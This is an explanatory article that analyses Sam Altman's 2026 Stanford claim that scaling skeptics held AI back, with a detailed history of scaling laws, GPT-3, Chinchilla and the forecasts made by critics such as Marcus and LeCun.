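# Sam Altman's 2026 Stanford claim that scaling skeptics held AI back

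## What Altman said at Stanford, and when

In the spring of 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a class at Stanford University that a generation of scientists had held artificial intelligence back by being too certain of what scaling would not produce. Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters, data or computation. Altman was answering a question about Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist and regards large language models as a dead end. The exchange was part of a long dispute about how much ability a machine gains from scale alone, and whether some abilities need a different design.

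A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Its makers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pre-training is the first and largest training stage, when the model learns to predict text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. LeCun's side of the argument also uses the term "world model", which means a system's internal way of predicting how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions.

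### The answer

Altman answered about doubters in general, not only LeCun. He said that scientists who were too confident about the limits of scaling had held the field back. The phrase "whole generation" in The Decoder's headline, *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, is the outlet's paraphrase and is not in quotation marks.

Altman then cited an OpenAI model that had just disproved a conjecture in geometry. Capable people had failed to resolve the conjecture for decades, and mathematicians were asking what the result meant for their profession. "So clearly, LLMs are capable of figuring out new knowledge," Altman said. He argued that the models had already passed human intelligence in some areas.

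Altman conceded that language models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that call for a lot of judgment, and that robotics will need world models. He still thought the data clearly supported his view of the trend: "Betting against LLMs scaling at this point feels quite misguided to me."

Altman said some able people keep making that bet because they have built an identity on a prediction and can't let go of it when the results contradict it. He applied the warning "in both directions", so it covers people who have staked their reputations on scaling as well as those who have staked them against it. He added that the "Twitter trolls" who had forecast OpenAI's failure for years did not bother him.

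### Four claims

The answer is short and moves quickly between statements that need quite different evidence.

1. Overconfident scientists held the field back. This is a claim about history, and a counterfactual one. Showing that prominent people doubted scaling and turned out to be wrong isn't enough to establish it. Their doubt must also have changed what somebody did, so that larger models arrived later than they otherwise would have.
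2. Language models already produce new knowledge. A single sound example is enough to make this true, and Altman gave one. The example does not tell anyone how often it happens, or in how many fields.
3. Language models will scale much further, so betting against them is misguided. This is a forecast. In the answer as The Decoder reported it, Altman attached no date to it and named no ability that the models would gain, which makes it hard to score.
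4. People who build an identity on a prediction cannot see contrary results. This may well be true of people in general, but it has no bearing on whether scaling works. A stubborn person can be right.

The order of Altman's answer makes it easier to accept one of these claims and then assume the next. Someone could accept that a model found a new result in geometry and still think that doubters didn't hold the field back, perhaps because the necessary chips did not exist any earlier. The geometry result is also weaker evidence against LeCun's "dead end" judgment than it might seem, because that judgment is about where a line of research finally leads, and a method can produce a good deal of new mathematics before it reaches a dead end. The result does refute the stronger view that a language model can only rearrange what people have already written.

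The weaknesses Altman concedes, in long tasks requiring judgment and in controlling robots, are close to the centre of what critics of language models say is missing. He and LeCun therefore agree more about what current models lack than the word "misguided" suggests. Altman expects the case for scaling to hold despite these weaknesses, while LeCun takes them as a sign that the approach itself is wrong.

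The third claim is also ambiguous. A company can scale the number of parameters, the amount of text, the computation it uses for training, or the computation a finished model uses for each answer. OpenAI (2026) describes the model behind the geometry result as a "general-purpose reasoning model", meaning a language model trained to write out long intermediate work before it answers. If "LLMs scaling" covers all of these kinds of scaling, someone who bet only that ever larger pre-training runs would stop producing worthwhile gains has not necessarily lost to Altman, because the two may have been betting on different things.

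### What he had said earlier in the talk

Altman had given some background before the question about LeCun came up. He recalled that leading researchers had dismissed the finding that models improve with size as barely a scientific result, and that researchers had wanted the available computing power divided among projects. He did not offer a theory of why scale works.

The historical claim needs a mechanism, and the last of these recollections gives one. A large training run uses many chips at once. If a laboratory divides its chips evenly among ten projects, each team can train a model with only about a tenth of the computation, and none will see an ability that appears only in larger models. All ten can then honestly report that they saw nothing special. Disdain for the result would also have held scaling back, since ambitious researchers tend to avoid work that their seniors consider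 trivial.

Altman is still an interested witness, since his company took the other side and did very well out of it. The choices he describes may also have been prudent. When nobody knows which idea will work, it makes sense to spread resources over several, and that looks like a mistake only after one of them has succeeded. His account supports the view that doubt affected how people wanted to use computing power, but a recollection can't establish how much time was lost as a result.

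Nobody had a theory from which to derive where scaling would stop, which undermines anyone who was certain it would stop at a particular point. It also means that Altman's forecast rests on little besides the record so far. The investor Anjney Midha, one of the course's two instructors, had made the same point to students in his opening lecture, which the class published through its podcast, Frontier Systems. He reminded them that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation, are "empirical, not predictive". That seems too strong, since people do use these formulas to plan training runs and the plans often work out. But a curve fitted to past experiments does not explain why the trend should continue.

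Much of the rest of the talk was about supply. 李 covered it for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则，而智能将成为人类社会的下一代公用事业* (roughly, "cheap tokens are reshaping the rules of start-ups, and intelligence will be society's next utility"). According to 李, Altman described a huge shortage of computing power and thought it would persist in some sense for as long as AI keeps improving, because people will use more intelligence as it gets cheaper. He compared the industry to the early electricity companies, which won customers by selling light at night rather than electricity itself. Asked what he would work on as a student, he chose making inference (running models after training) cheaper and more plentiful over building a new model.

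These remarks fit the forecast about scaling and show how much OpenAI's business depends on it. A company that expects demand for computing power to exceed supply for years has a strong reason to believe that more computation will keep producing better models. By Altman's own standard, that would make it hard for the company to see contrary results.

### The date

Altman almost certainly gave the talk on Thursday 21 May 2026, though that date is inferred. Most accounts place the remarks in June because the video appeared on 15 June and press reports followed within a week.

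Altman told the class that the geometry result had come "yesterday". OpenAI announced it on Wednesday 20 May. According to the course page, Stanford University's *CS 153* (2026), the class met on Tuesdays and Thursdays from noon to 1:20 pm, and the quarter ran from 30 March to 3 June. Four regular meetings remained after the announcement, on 21, 26 and 28 May and 2 June, and only the 21 May meeting was the day after it.

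No public timetable can confirm this, because Stanford withheld speakers' dates until the day of class "for security purposes", according to an earlier version of the course page. The instructors also hosted a live online session on Fridays, but that week's Friday was two days after the announcement, and the moderator greeted Altman by asking how it felt to be back, which suits an in-person visit.

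When Altman spoke, the result he cited had been public for about a day. Outside mathematicians had already checked the proof, and OpenAI released their companion paper with it, so he was not relying on his company's word alone. But the wider field had hardly had time to respond. His remark that mathematicians were asking what the result meant for their profession describes a first reaction. The video came out three and a half weeks after the talk, and people who watched it in late June could easily take that reaction for a considered one.

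Altman had already spoken at Stanford that year, on 14 February, when he opened TreeHacks, the university's annual student hackathon, before more than 1,000 students. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reported his prediction that students who were then sophomores would "graduate into a world with AGI in it". The newspaper explained AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can learn and apply knowledge at a human level or above. A sophomore in February 2026 would normally graduate in the spring of 2028, so this forecast has a date, unlike the one in May. The two forecasts are slightly in tension, because if general intelligence includes good judgment over very long tasks, the weakness he conceded in May has to disappear within about two years.

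### The class and its instructors

CS 153, "Frontier Systems", had begun four years earlier as "Security at Scale", with 50 students. By 2026 it had become a series of visits by the heads of AI companies, which Midha called an "AI Coachella" after the music festival. The Stanford Daily's *500 and counting* (2026) described a full class of 500 with a waiting list, and students who learned who each guest was only when the guest walked in. The instructors put the sessions on YouTube, where the opening lecture had passed 230,000 views by mid-April. Altman was speaking to a large room of mostly computer science students and, with some delay, to the public.

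The moderator was most likely Midha. He opened by telling Altman that two classes from his own time as a Stanford student had inspired the course. They were a seminar on computers and the open society with the Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd, and Altman's 2014 class on how to start a start-up. The dates fit Midha, who received both his degrees from Stanford in 2015.

He has a large stake in the question he was moderating. According to a16z's *Anjney Midha*, his profile at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he sits on the boards of seven AI companies: Black Forest Labs, Luma AI, Mistral, Sesame, LMArena, OpenRouter and Periodic Labs. All but Mistral had someone on the course's published list of speakers. He was also an early personal investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), an interview released five weeks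 before Altman's visit, advertised his reasons for thinking the rumour that "Scaling Laws are Dead" was "dangerously wrong".

Roof reported in *Andreessen Horowitz General Partner Midha to Establish Compute Firm* that Midha told colleagues he was setting up his newest company, AMP, to supply computing power and capital to leading AI teams. AMP also sponsored the computing power the students used for their projects. Michael Abbott, the other instructor, previously worked at Apple, Twitter, General Motors and the venture firm Kleiner Perkins.

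In his opening lecture, Midha showed the students a list of the AI laboratories he had worked with, called it a disclosure list and told them "I'm biased". He said he and Abbott had tried to balance their own views with speakers from as many parts of the industry as they could. The speakers came from many parts of it, including chipmakers, cloud companies, investors and the US government. LeCun was not on the published list of speakers.

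Midha's stake in Anthropic gave him no reason to flatter OpenAI in particular, but he and Altman, his guest, already had similar views of the history of scaling. The investment firm a16z says Midha helped the engineers behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, when they left to found Anthropic, and that most of the industry then doubted scaling laws would hold. In this account, as in Altman's, a few believers saw what the doubters missed. But a16z was praising its own partner, so its account is weak evidence that most of the industry had doubts.

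## Before 2020: early signs that larger models do better

Published papers show more reliably what researchers thought about scaling before 2020, and what they had reason to think. The first clear result concerned data. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) were trying to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. They could either design a better algorithm or give an existing one more text, and they tried more text first.

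The task was to pick the right word from a set that writers confuse, such as "to", "two" and "too". The researchers trained four existing algorithms on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. All four were still improving at a billion. Accuracy at telling "among" from "between" rose from 82% with a million words to 90% with a billion. The paper showed that every algorithm had a lot to gain from more data, so rankings based on small samples meant little. Many people remember it as proof that more data beats a better algorithm, which is a stronger claim.

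Banko and Brill's task was unusual because any well-edited text already contains the right answers. Most language tasks needed people to label examples by hand, and Banko and Brill did not expect anyone to label a billion words soon. When they let the algorithms label new text themselves, accuracy rose for a while and then fell. Predicting the next word also needs no hand labeling, which is much of the reason language models could later learn from so much text.

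The next sign came from image recognition. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures, recalled that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data", according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described a network of 60 million parameters, now known as AlexNet. They trained it on 1.2 million of those pictures for five or six days, using two graphics chips (GPUs). In that year's ImageNet contest, the network's five best guesses missed the correct label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The researchers expected to improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

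AlexNet owed its success to its design as well as its scale. It was a convolutional network, a design LeCun had pioneered, which builds in the assumption that an object stays the same object when it moves across the picture. Its makers wrote that a model needs such prior knowledge to make up for the data it lacks.

### How much more data buys

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how much a given increase in data improved results in four fields, something the earlier work had not shown. They cut each training set into portions, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the model size that did best on each portion. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

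In every field the error followed a power law, error ≈ α·m^β, where m is the number of training examples, α is a constant and β is a negative exponent that sets how steeply the error falls. Each doubling of the data therefore cuts the error by the same percentage. The last column below is calculated from the exponents and assumes the curve continues.

| Field | What counts as error | Exponent β | Data needed to halve it |
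|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Wrong first guesses | −0.309 | about 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | about 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | about 225 times |
| Predicting words | Loss | −0.066 | about 39,000 times |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The language curves were the most regular of the four, but they fell the slowest. A reader of this table in 2017 could reasonably have concluded that language was the worst place to rely on scale, because nobody knew what abilities a small drop in loss would bring.

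Hestness and colleagues also found that a better model design lowered the whole curve but did not change its slope. The slope for word prediction was so shallow that a design that cut the loss by 14% helped as much as training on ten times as much text. A researcher with few chips therefore had good reason to work on a promising design idea.

Some of the paper's details bear on Altman's story about dividing up computing power. Image networks that saw fewer than about 25 pictures per category did no better than guessing, so a small experiment can show nothing. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860. The larger language models deviated from the curve until the team retuned their training settings, so someone who simply enlarged a model could have honestly reported that scaling had stopped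 working. But the paper also suggested testing new designs on small datasets, once these were big enough for the curve to apply, which is an argument for many small projects.

### From the transformer to GPT-2

The transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, made it easier to use more chips in training. The recurrent networks it replaced processed text one token at a time, so adding chips did not help much. A transformer processes all the positions in a text at once during training. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the design, reported a BLEU score of 28.4 for English-to-German translation. BLEU measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. The best earlier system had scored 26.4 with more than three times the computation.

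The paper also compared transformers of several sizes and noted that "as expected, bigger models are better". This was half a sentence in a paper about a new design. The evidence wasn't entirely consistent, since a version with 80 million parameters predicted words slightly better than the standard 65-million-parameter version but translated slightly worse.

OpenAI then trained transformers to predict the next word. GPT-1, in June 2018, had about 117 million parameters and learned from several thousand books. After further training for each task, it beat the best earlier results on nine of twelve. GPT-2, in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from about eight million web pages, and OpenAI tested it on tasks without further training. Larger versions generally did better. On one set of factual questions, the largest answered about 4% correctly, some five times as many as the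 smallest. Systems built to answer such questions got 30 to 50% right.

By the end of 2019, a well-informed researcher could know that error falls predictably with more data, provided the model grows too, and that a text predictor picks up some tasks nobody trained it to do. It was much less clear how fast error falls as the model grows. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) noted in its review of earlier work on image networks that nobody had yet described this effect in a way that allowed predictions. OpenAI published its formulas for language models in January 2020.

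### Why most researchers carried on as before

Researchers are rewarded for new methods, and running a known method on more data gave an ambitious student little to publish. Banko and Brill complained in 2001 that a large share of papers compared algorithms on the same small datasets. The transformer paper gave the effect of size only half a sentence, which suggests that researchers thought it too obvious to discuss. This fits Altman's memory of leading researchers who thought it barely a scientific result.

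Money also limited who could check these results. A university group could repeat AlexNet with two graphics cards, and a well-equipped department could manage the 28 GPU-days needed to train the larger transformer. The Baidu curves took more than 600 times as much GPU time as that transformer, so few academics could have checked them.

Caution was also scientifically reasonable because nobody could be sure what the tests measured. *Deep Learning*, a 2018 critique by the New York University psychologist Gary Marcus, described an experiment on systems that answered questions about a short passage. When the experimenters added a misleading sentence to the passage, average accuracy across sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. A program that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a slightly different height. Hestness and colleagues had measured error on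 examples much like the training examples, so the larger models behind their smooth curves may just have been getting better at familiar material.

### Marcus's case against deep learning alone

Most of the ten problems Marcus listed stem from one, which in Marcus's view is that neural networks work well on inputs between their training examples and badly on inputs beyond them. In 1997 he had trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers. The networks handled new even numbers but failed on every odd one, giving 14 for 15, for example. Adding more units or layers did not help.

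This is a serious objection to scale itself. One reply is that a model trained on enough text will rarely have to go beyond what it has seen. Marcus partly concedes this, writing that with infinite data and computation there might be little need for any other technique. The disagreement is then about how much of what people want from a machine a very large body of text would cover, which nothing published by January 2018 could settle.

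Marcus's more specific judgments have held up less well. He thought deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and language models now answer such questions easily. He had a stronger case that networks need far more examples than people do and are hard to inspect. Nine of his ten headings contain the words "thus far", and he wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several. His position was milder than the certainty Altman complained of, although he did conclude firmly that human-level AI would need other kinds of solution.

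The reception was hostile. Within a day, Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine-learning researcher, called the paper disappointing, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, said Dietterich was "exactly right" and that Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations.

By 2018, someone who doubted deep learning in general was arguing against many of the field's leading figures. The doubt relevant to Altman's claim came from within the field, where people who believed in neural networks disagreed about whether to enlarge the existing ones or invent better ones. Synced reported that even LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had agreed at a Montreal conference in October 2017 that deep learning research was no longer on the fast track.

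### The early believers

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, saw the effect early in speech recognition. He was the first author of Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which Hestness and colleagues cite for showing that the errors of a model with 68 million parameters fell along a power law as it was trained on more audio. Amodei has since said in interviews that in 2017, at OpenAI, he wrote an internal document arguing that a "big blob of compute", with enough data and a suitable training goal, matters more than clever methods. This account is his own, given years later, and it credits him with having been right. Ilya Sutskever's early belief is easier to document because he co-wrote the AlexNet paper, which included the forecast about faster chips. He was later OpenAI's chief scientist when it built the first GPT models.

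The best-known public statement was *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It argued that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, he wrote, researchers built in what they knew and did better for a while, then stalled until large-scale search or learning overtook their methods. He called building in human knowledge a colossal waste of researchers' time, and blamed it partly on psychological commitment.

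Altman's Stanford answer is close to this argument, but the essay supports him less than it seems to. Sutton does not mention language models, and he names search alongside learning as a method that scales. He also says that the winning methods succeeded once massive computation became available. If progress depended on cheap computation, the doubters may have wasted their own time without delaying anyone else.

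The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the following week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that AI still relied on human ingenuity, but in different parts of the work. People designed the convolutional networks, chose the training routine and assembled the labelled data, so he called it "sleight of hand" to credit computation alone. He also pointed out that chips were improving more slowly and that the largest networks already cost more than individuals or even large university departments could pay, which he thought made such networks a poor basis for further progress.

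Brooks was right about the universities and about the ingenuity, of which the transformer is a good example, but he underestimated how much companies would pay. The Baidu results are consistent with both his view and Sutton's, since better designs lowered the error and more data kept lowering it at the same rate. Brooks mentions that at a two-day workshop on deep learning that month, designing special structure for each task was much more popular than Sutton's view. This is a passing remark about one meeting, but Brooks wrote it at the time and had no stake in OpenAI's version of the story.

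### LeCun's earlier turn in the minority

Leading neural-network researchers had themselves faced skepticism before their approach was accepted. According to *Neural Net Worth* in Communications of the ACM, neural networks were in disrepute when Hinton began his graduate work in 1972. Around the time of AlexNet, a leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks. When LeCun, Hinton and Bengio won the Turing Award, Hinton told the University of Toronto that it was a sort of acceptance "that this stuff isn't crazy".

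LeCun had also long championed self-supervised learning, the training method that made language models work. A system trained this way learns by predicting missing or future parts of its input, with no human labels. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation published in *Daedalus* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls that he worked on prediction in video for at least ten years before the method succeeded with text. He hoped that a machine that could predict a video would come to understand how the world works, but video turned out to be much harder than text. He "wasn't particularly interested" in language, and it surprised him that such a simple form of prediction worked so well there.

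Marcus noted in 2018 that LeCun wanted to replace labelled datasets with things like movies, so this isn't just hindsight. LeCun was right about the method but wrong about which material it would succeed with first. That forecasting error is different from refusing to believe that machines could learn by prediction at scale.

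## 2020 to 2022: scaling laws, GPT-3 and what critics said scale could not do

Altman told the Stanford class that some people had simply looked at the graphs. He most likely meant plots like those in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, nearly all of them at OpenAI. The team trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured each one's loss on web text. When they plotted loss against size on logarithmic scales, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the points fell close to a straight line.

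A straight line on such a plot is a power law, the kind of curve the Baidu team had found for data. For a model with plenty of text to learn from, the formula is:

L(N) ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. Since 10^−0.076 is about 0.84, ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.84, whatever the model's original size. For a model the size of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30, which means the model typically assigned the right token a probability of about 10%. For a model ten times larger, it gives a loss of about 1.93, or a probability of about 14%.

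Kaplan and colleagues found similar lines for data and for computation. The last two columns below follow from their exponents, if the lines continue.

| What grows | Exponent | Ten times as much multiplies the loss by | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 0.84 | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 0.80 | about 1,500 times |
| Training compute, well spent | 0.050 | 0.89 | about 1 million times |

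The gains were about as slow as the Baidu results had suggested, but the line for compute stayed straight over more than six orders of magnitude. The team also found that changing a transformer's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 moved the loss by only a few percent. But older recurrent networks matched transformers only at the start of a passage and did worse further in, so the results did not show that scale makes design irrelevant.

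### The correction of 2022, and the correction of the correction

The 2020 paper recommended that a laboratory with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. By early 2022 the biggest models had 175 to 530 billion parameters, and most had trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was the wrong split. Working at DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

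L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion.

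Much of the earlier error came from the training schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the network shrink over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, so the loss they measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. Most of their models were also much smaller than those in the new study.

To test the new recipe, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Human forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4% by June 2023. The people who trusted the graphs in 2020 were right that larger compute budgets would produce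 better models, but for the next two years they built models several times too large for their budgets.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users now often train a smaller model on far more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

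The Chinchilla formula also contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and the published formula did not fit them. The formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind had used 20. Its stated margin of error was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The DeepMind team confirmed that the main cause was that they had averaged the errors instead of adding them, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is 1.82 + 482/N^0.35 + 2085/D^0.37, which does imply about 20 tokens per parameter. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the exercise and also found that model size and data should grow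 together, with a margin of error more than forty times wider than the original.

The form of the equation is also open to doubt. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that it often fits worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that the fitted values can change with the network's design and the range of sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a scaling law as a local description of some experiments, not as a theorem.

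Kaplan and colleagues had said much the same in 2020, admitting that without a solid theory they could not easily tell when to trust their own formulas. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) has since provided a partial theory. It predicts the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text: how much easier the next token is to guess when more of the preceding text is visible, and how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. The predictions matched the measured curves.

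The 2020 team also guessed where their trend lines would stop holding. Two of their formulas contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and they suggested that transformers might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. Developers have since trained on far more tokens than that and kept getting better models. The contradiction arose mainly because the old recipe added data much more slowly than the Chinchilla recipe does.

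### What the loss does not tell you

All these formulas predict a model's loss, but not which abilities it will have at that loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth curves might hide seemingly sudden changes in ability.

For example, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for DeepMind's Gopher and 1.97 for its Chinchilla, a difference of just over 1%. Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU, yet it did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Nobody could have worked out either result from the curve. Someone who looked at the graphs in 2020 had good reason to expect better prediction of text, but expecting mathematics or sound judgment to follow required a further guess that the graphs did not test.

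### GPT-3

OpenAI spent heavily on that guess. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown, Mann and colleagues, described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 needed about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or ten years on a machine doing a million billion operations a second. The team also trained seven smaller versions, and the loss stayed close to the predicted line through another hundredfold increase in compute.

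GPT-3's novelty was in how people could use it. A user could write a few worked examples followed by a new question, and the model would often continue the pattern, with no change to its parameters. GPT-2 had answered about 4% of the factual questions correctly, and GPT-3 answered 30% correctly when given examples.

GPT-3's arithmetic improved sharply with model size, which the loss curve had not shown. The version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit sums right about half the time and nearly always failed at anything harder. The full model got 100% of two-digit additions and 80% of three-digit ones right. Memorization can't explain much of this, since the team searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Most of GPT-3's other results, by contrast, improved gradually with size.

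GPT-3 also had weaknesses. It solved only 21% of two-step arithmetic problems such as 9 × (7 + 5). It did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence followed from another, and it had trouble with whether cheese would melt in a fridge.

Researchers were impressed by GPT-3, with reservations. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a workshop with OpenAI and several universities found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scale, and that several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called the behaviour surprising but noted that specialized systems still led on some tests. Altman wrote on Twitter in July 2020 that the hype was "way too much". LeCun was harsher, and that October he compared scaling up language models to reach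 intelligence with building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon.

### Predictions that failed

The skeptics' claim about scaling itself failed fastest. In April 2020, *Experience Grounds Language*, by Bisk, Holtzman and ten others including Yoshua Bengio, argued that text alone was reaching diminishing returns. It drew partly on LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. Doubling the size of the largest models had gained only 1.5 points, and the first version of the paper concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". A few weeks later, GPT-3 raised the record from 68% to 76%, and to 86% with worked examples. A revised version of the paper granted that scale would bring further gains but said the curve was quickly flattening. It counted 25% of the test as unsolved, although GPT-3 had missed only 14% with examples.

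They also listed questions that they thought would take more than text to answer, such as whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make a better frisbee. They expected even a system that had watched endless video to fail, because it had never thrown anything. Language models now answer the question easily.

LeCun made a similar prediction, his best known, in January 2022 in *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move too, but he believed no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Language models were answering the question correctly within about a year. The test was imperfect, because the interview itself put the answer into writing and many later models also learned from pictures. But his premise was weak from the start, because people have written a great deal about trays, carts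 and ships, and a model can infer the general rule from such descriptions without seeing it stated.

LeCun still favoured learning by prediction, and in the same interview he called filling in the blanks "our best shot" at intelligence. He also argued more broadly that people learn most of what they know by observing the world, and he repeated this in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024). A model's ability to describe the pushed table does not refute that argument, since describing a movement is much easier than controlling one.

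In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps the cable between two people on separate islands, learns the patterns in their messages and starts replying in place of one of them. When the other person reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Taken as a forecast about language models, this failed, because they give sensible advice in emergencies that nobody has described in quite the same words before. However, the octopus had read only two people's small talk, while a language model has read a large share of what people have published, including a lot of information about bears.

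### Predictions that held up better

Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. He argued that larger models would remain unreliable, keep making things up and struggle with compositionality, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts.

The title was badly wrong as a forecast that progress would stall. The complaint about compositionality was fair at the time, as GPT-3's trouble with two-step sums suggests, but later models handle such sums and far longer chains of reasoning. Marcus was closer to right about reliability. Models in 2026 still state falsehoods with confidence, though much less often than in 2022. Even a low error rate matters in long tasks, because a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. At Stanford, Altman conceded a similar weakness on very long tasks.

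Scale did help with truthfulness. In the same month as Marcus's essay, Hoffmann and colleagues reported results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Gopher scored 29.5% and Chinchilla 43.6% when given no examples. Earlier research had suggested that better text prediction would not help on this test, because a model that predicts human writing well also reproduces human errors.

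"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, contains one of the better forecasts of the limits of scale. Brown and colleagues, including Amodei and Sutskever, two of the earliest believers in scale, wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits". They thought developers would probably need to add something else, and suggested learning the training objective from people, reinforcement learning and images. Developers later added all three, and the reasoning models that followed depend heavily on reinforcement learning, so it is hard to credit the later successes to larger pre-training runs alone. This supports critics who doubted only pre-training more than it supports Marcus, who wanted developers to build in explicit symbols and rules. A language model that runs a program to check its sums is arguably a hybrid of the kind he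 had in mind, but the model still learned from data how to write the program.

### Alexander's reply to Marcus

In June 2022, Marcus also offered a bet to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Marcus predicted that if OpenAI gave him unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and a colleague would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected Marcus to win. Marcus would have won, since GPT-4, released in March 2023, made many such mistakes. But the bet set a low bar, because a model could improve enormously and still make enough mistakes for Marcus to win.

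Alexander mainly objected that failures in small models cannot show where improvement will stop. GPT-3 was far larger than GPT-2 and made fewer mistakes. The human brain is about a thousand times larger than GPT-3, by a rough comparison that he called irresponsible. Marcus accepted that each model was better than the last, so Alexander asked why improvement should stop before human level. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. People don't usually take a child's mistakes as evidence that she lacks some essential part of the mind.

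This is a good reply to anyone who claims to know that scaling must fail. It does little to show that scaling will succeed, and Alexander said he was himself close to 50-50 on whether scale alone would produce an understanding of the world. He attached probabilities to five predictions:

- He gave 97% to a language model before 2030 that Marcus would admit was significantly better. This has come true on any reasonable reading.
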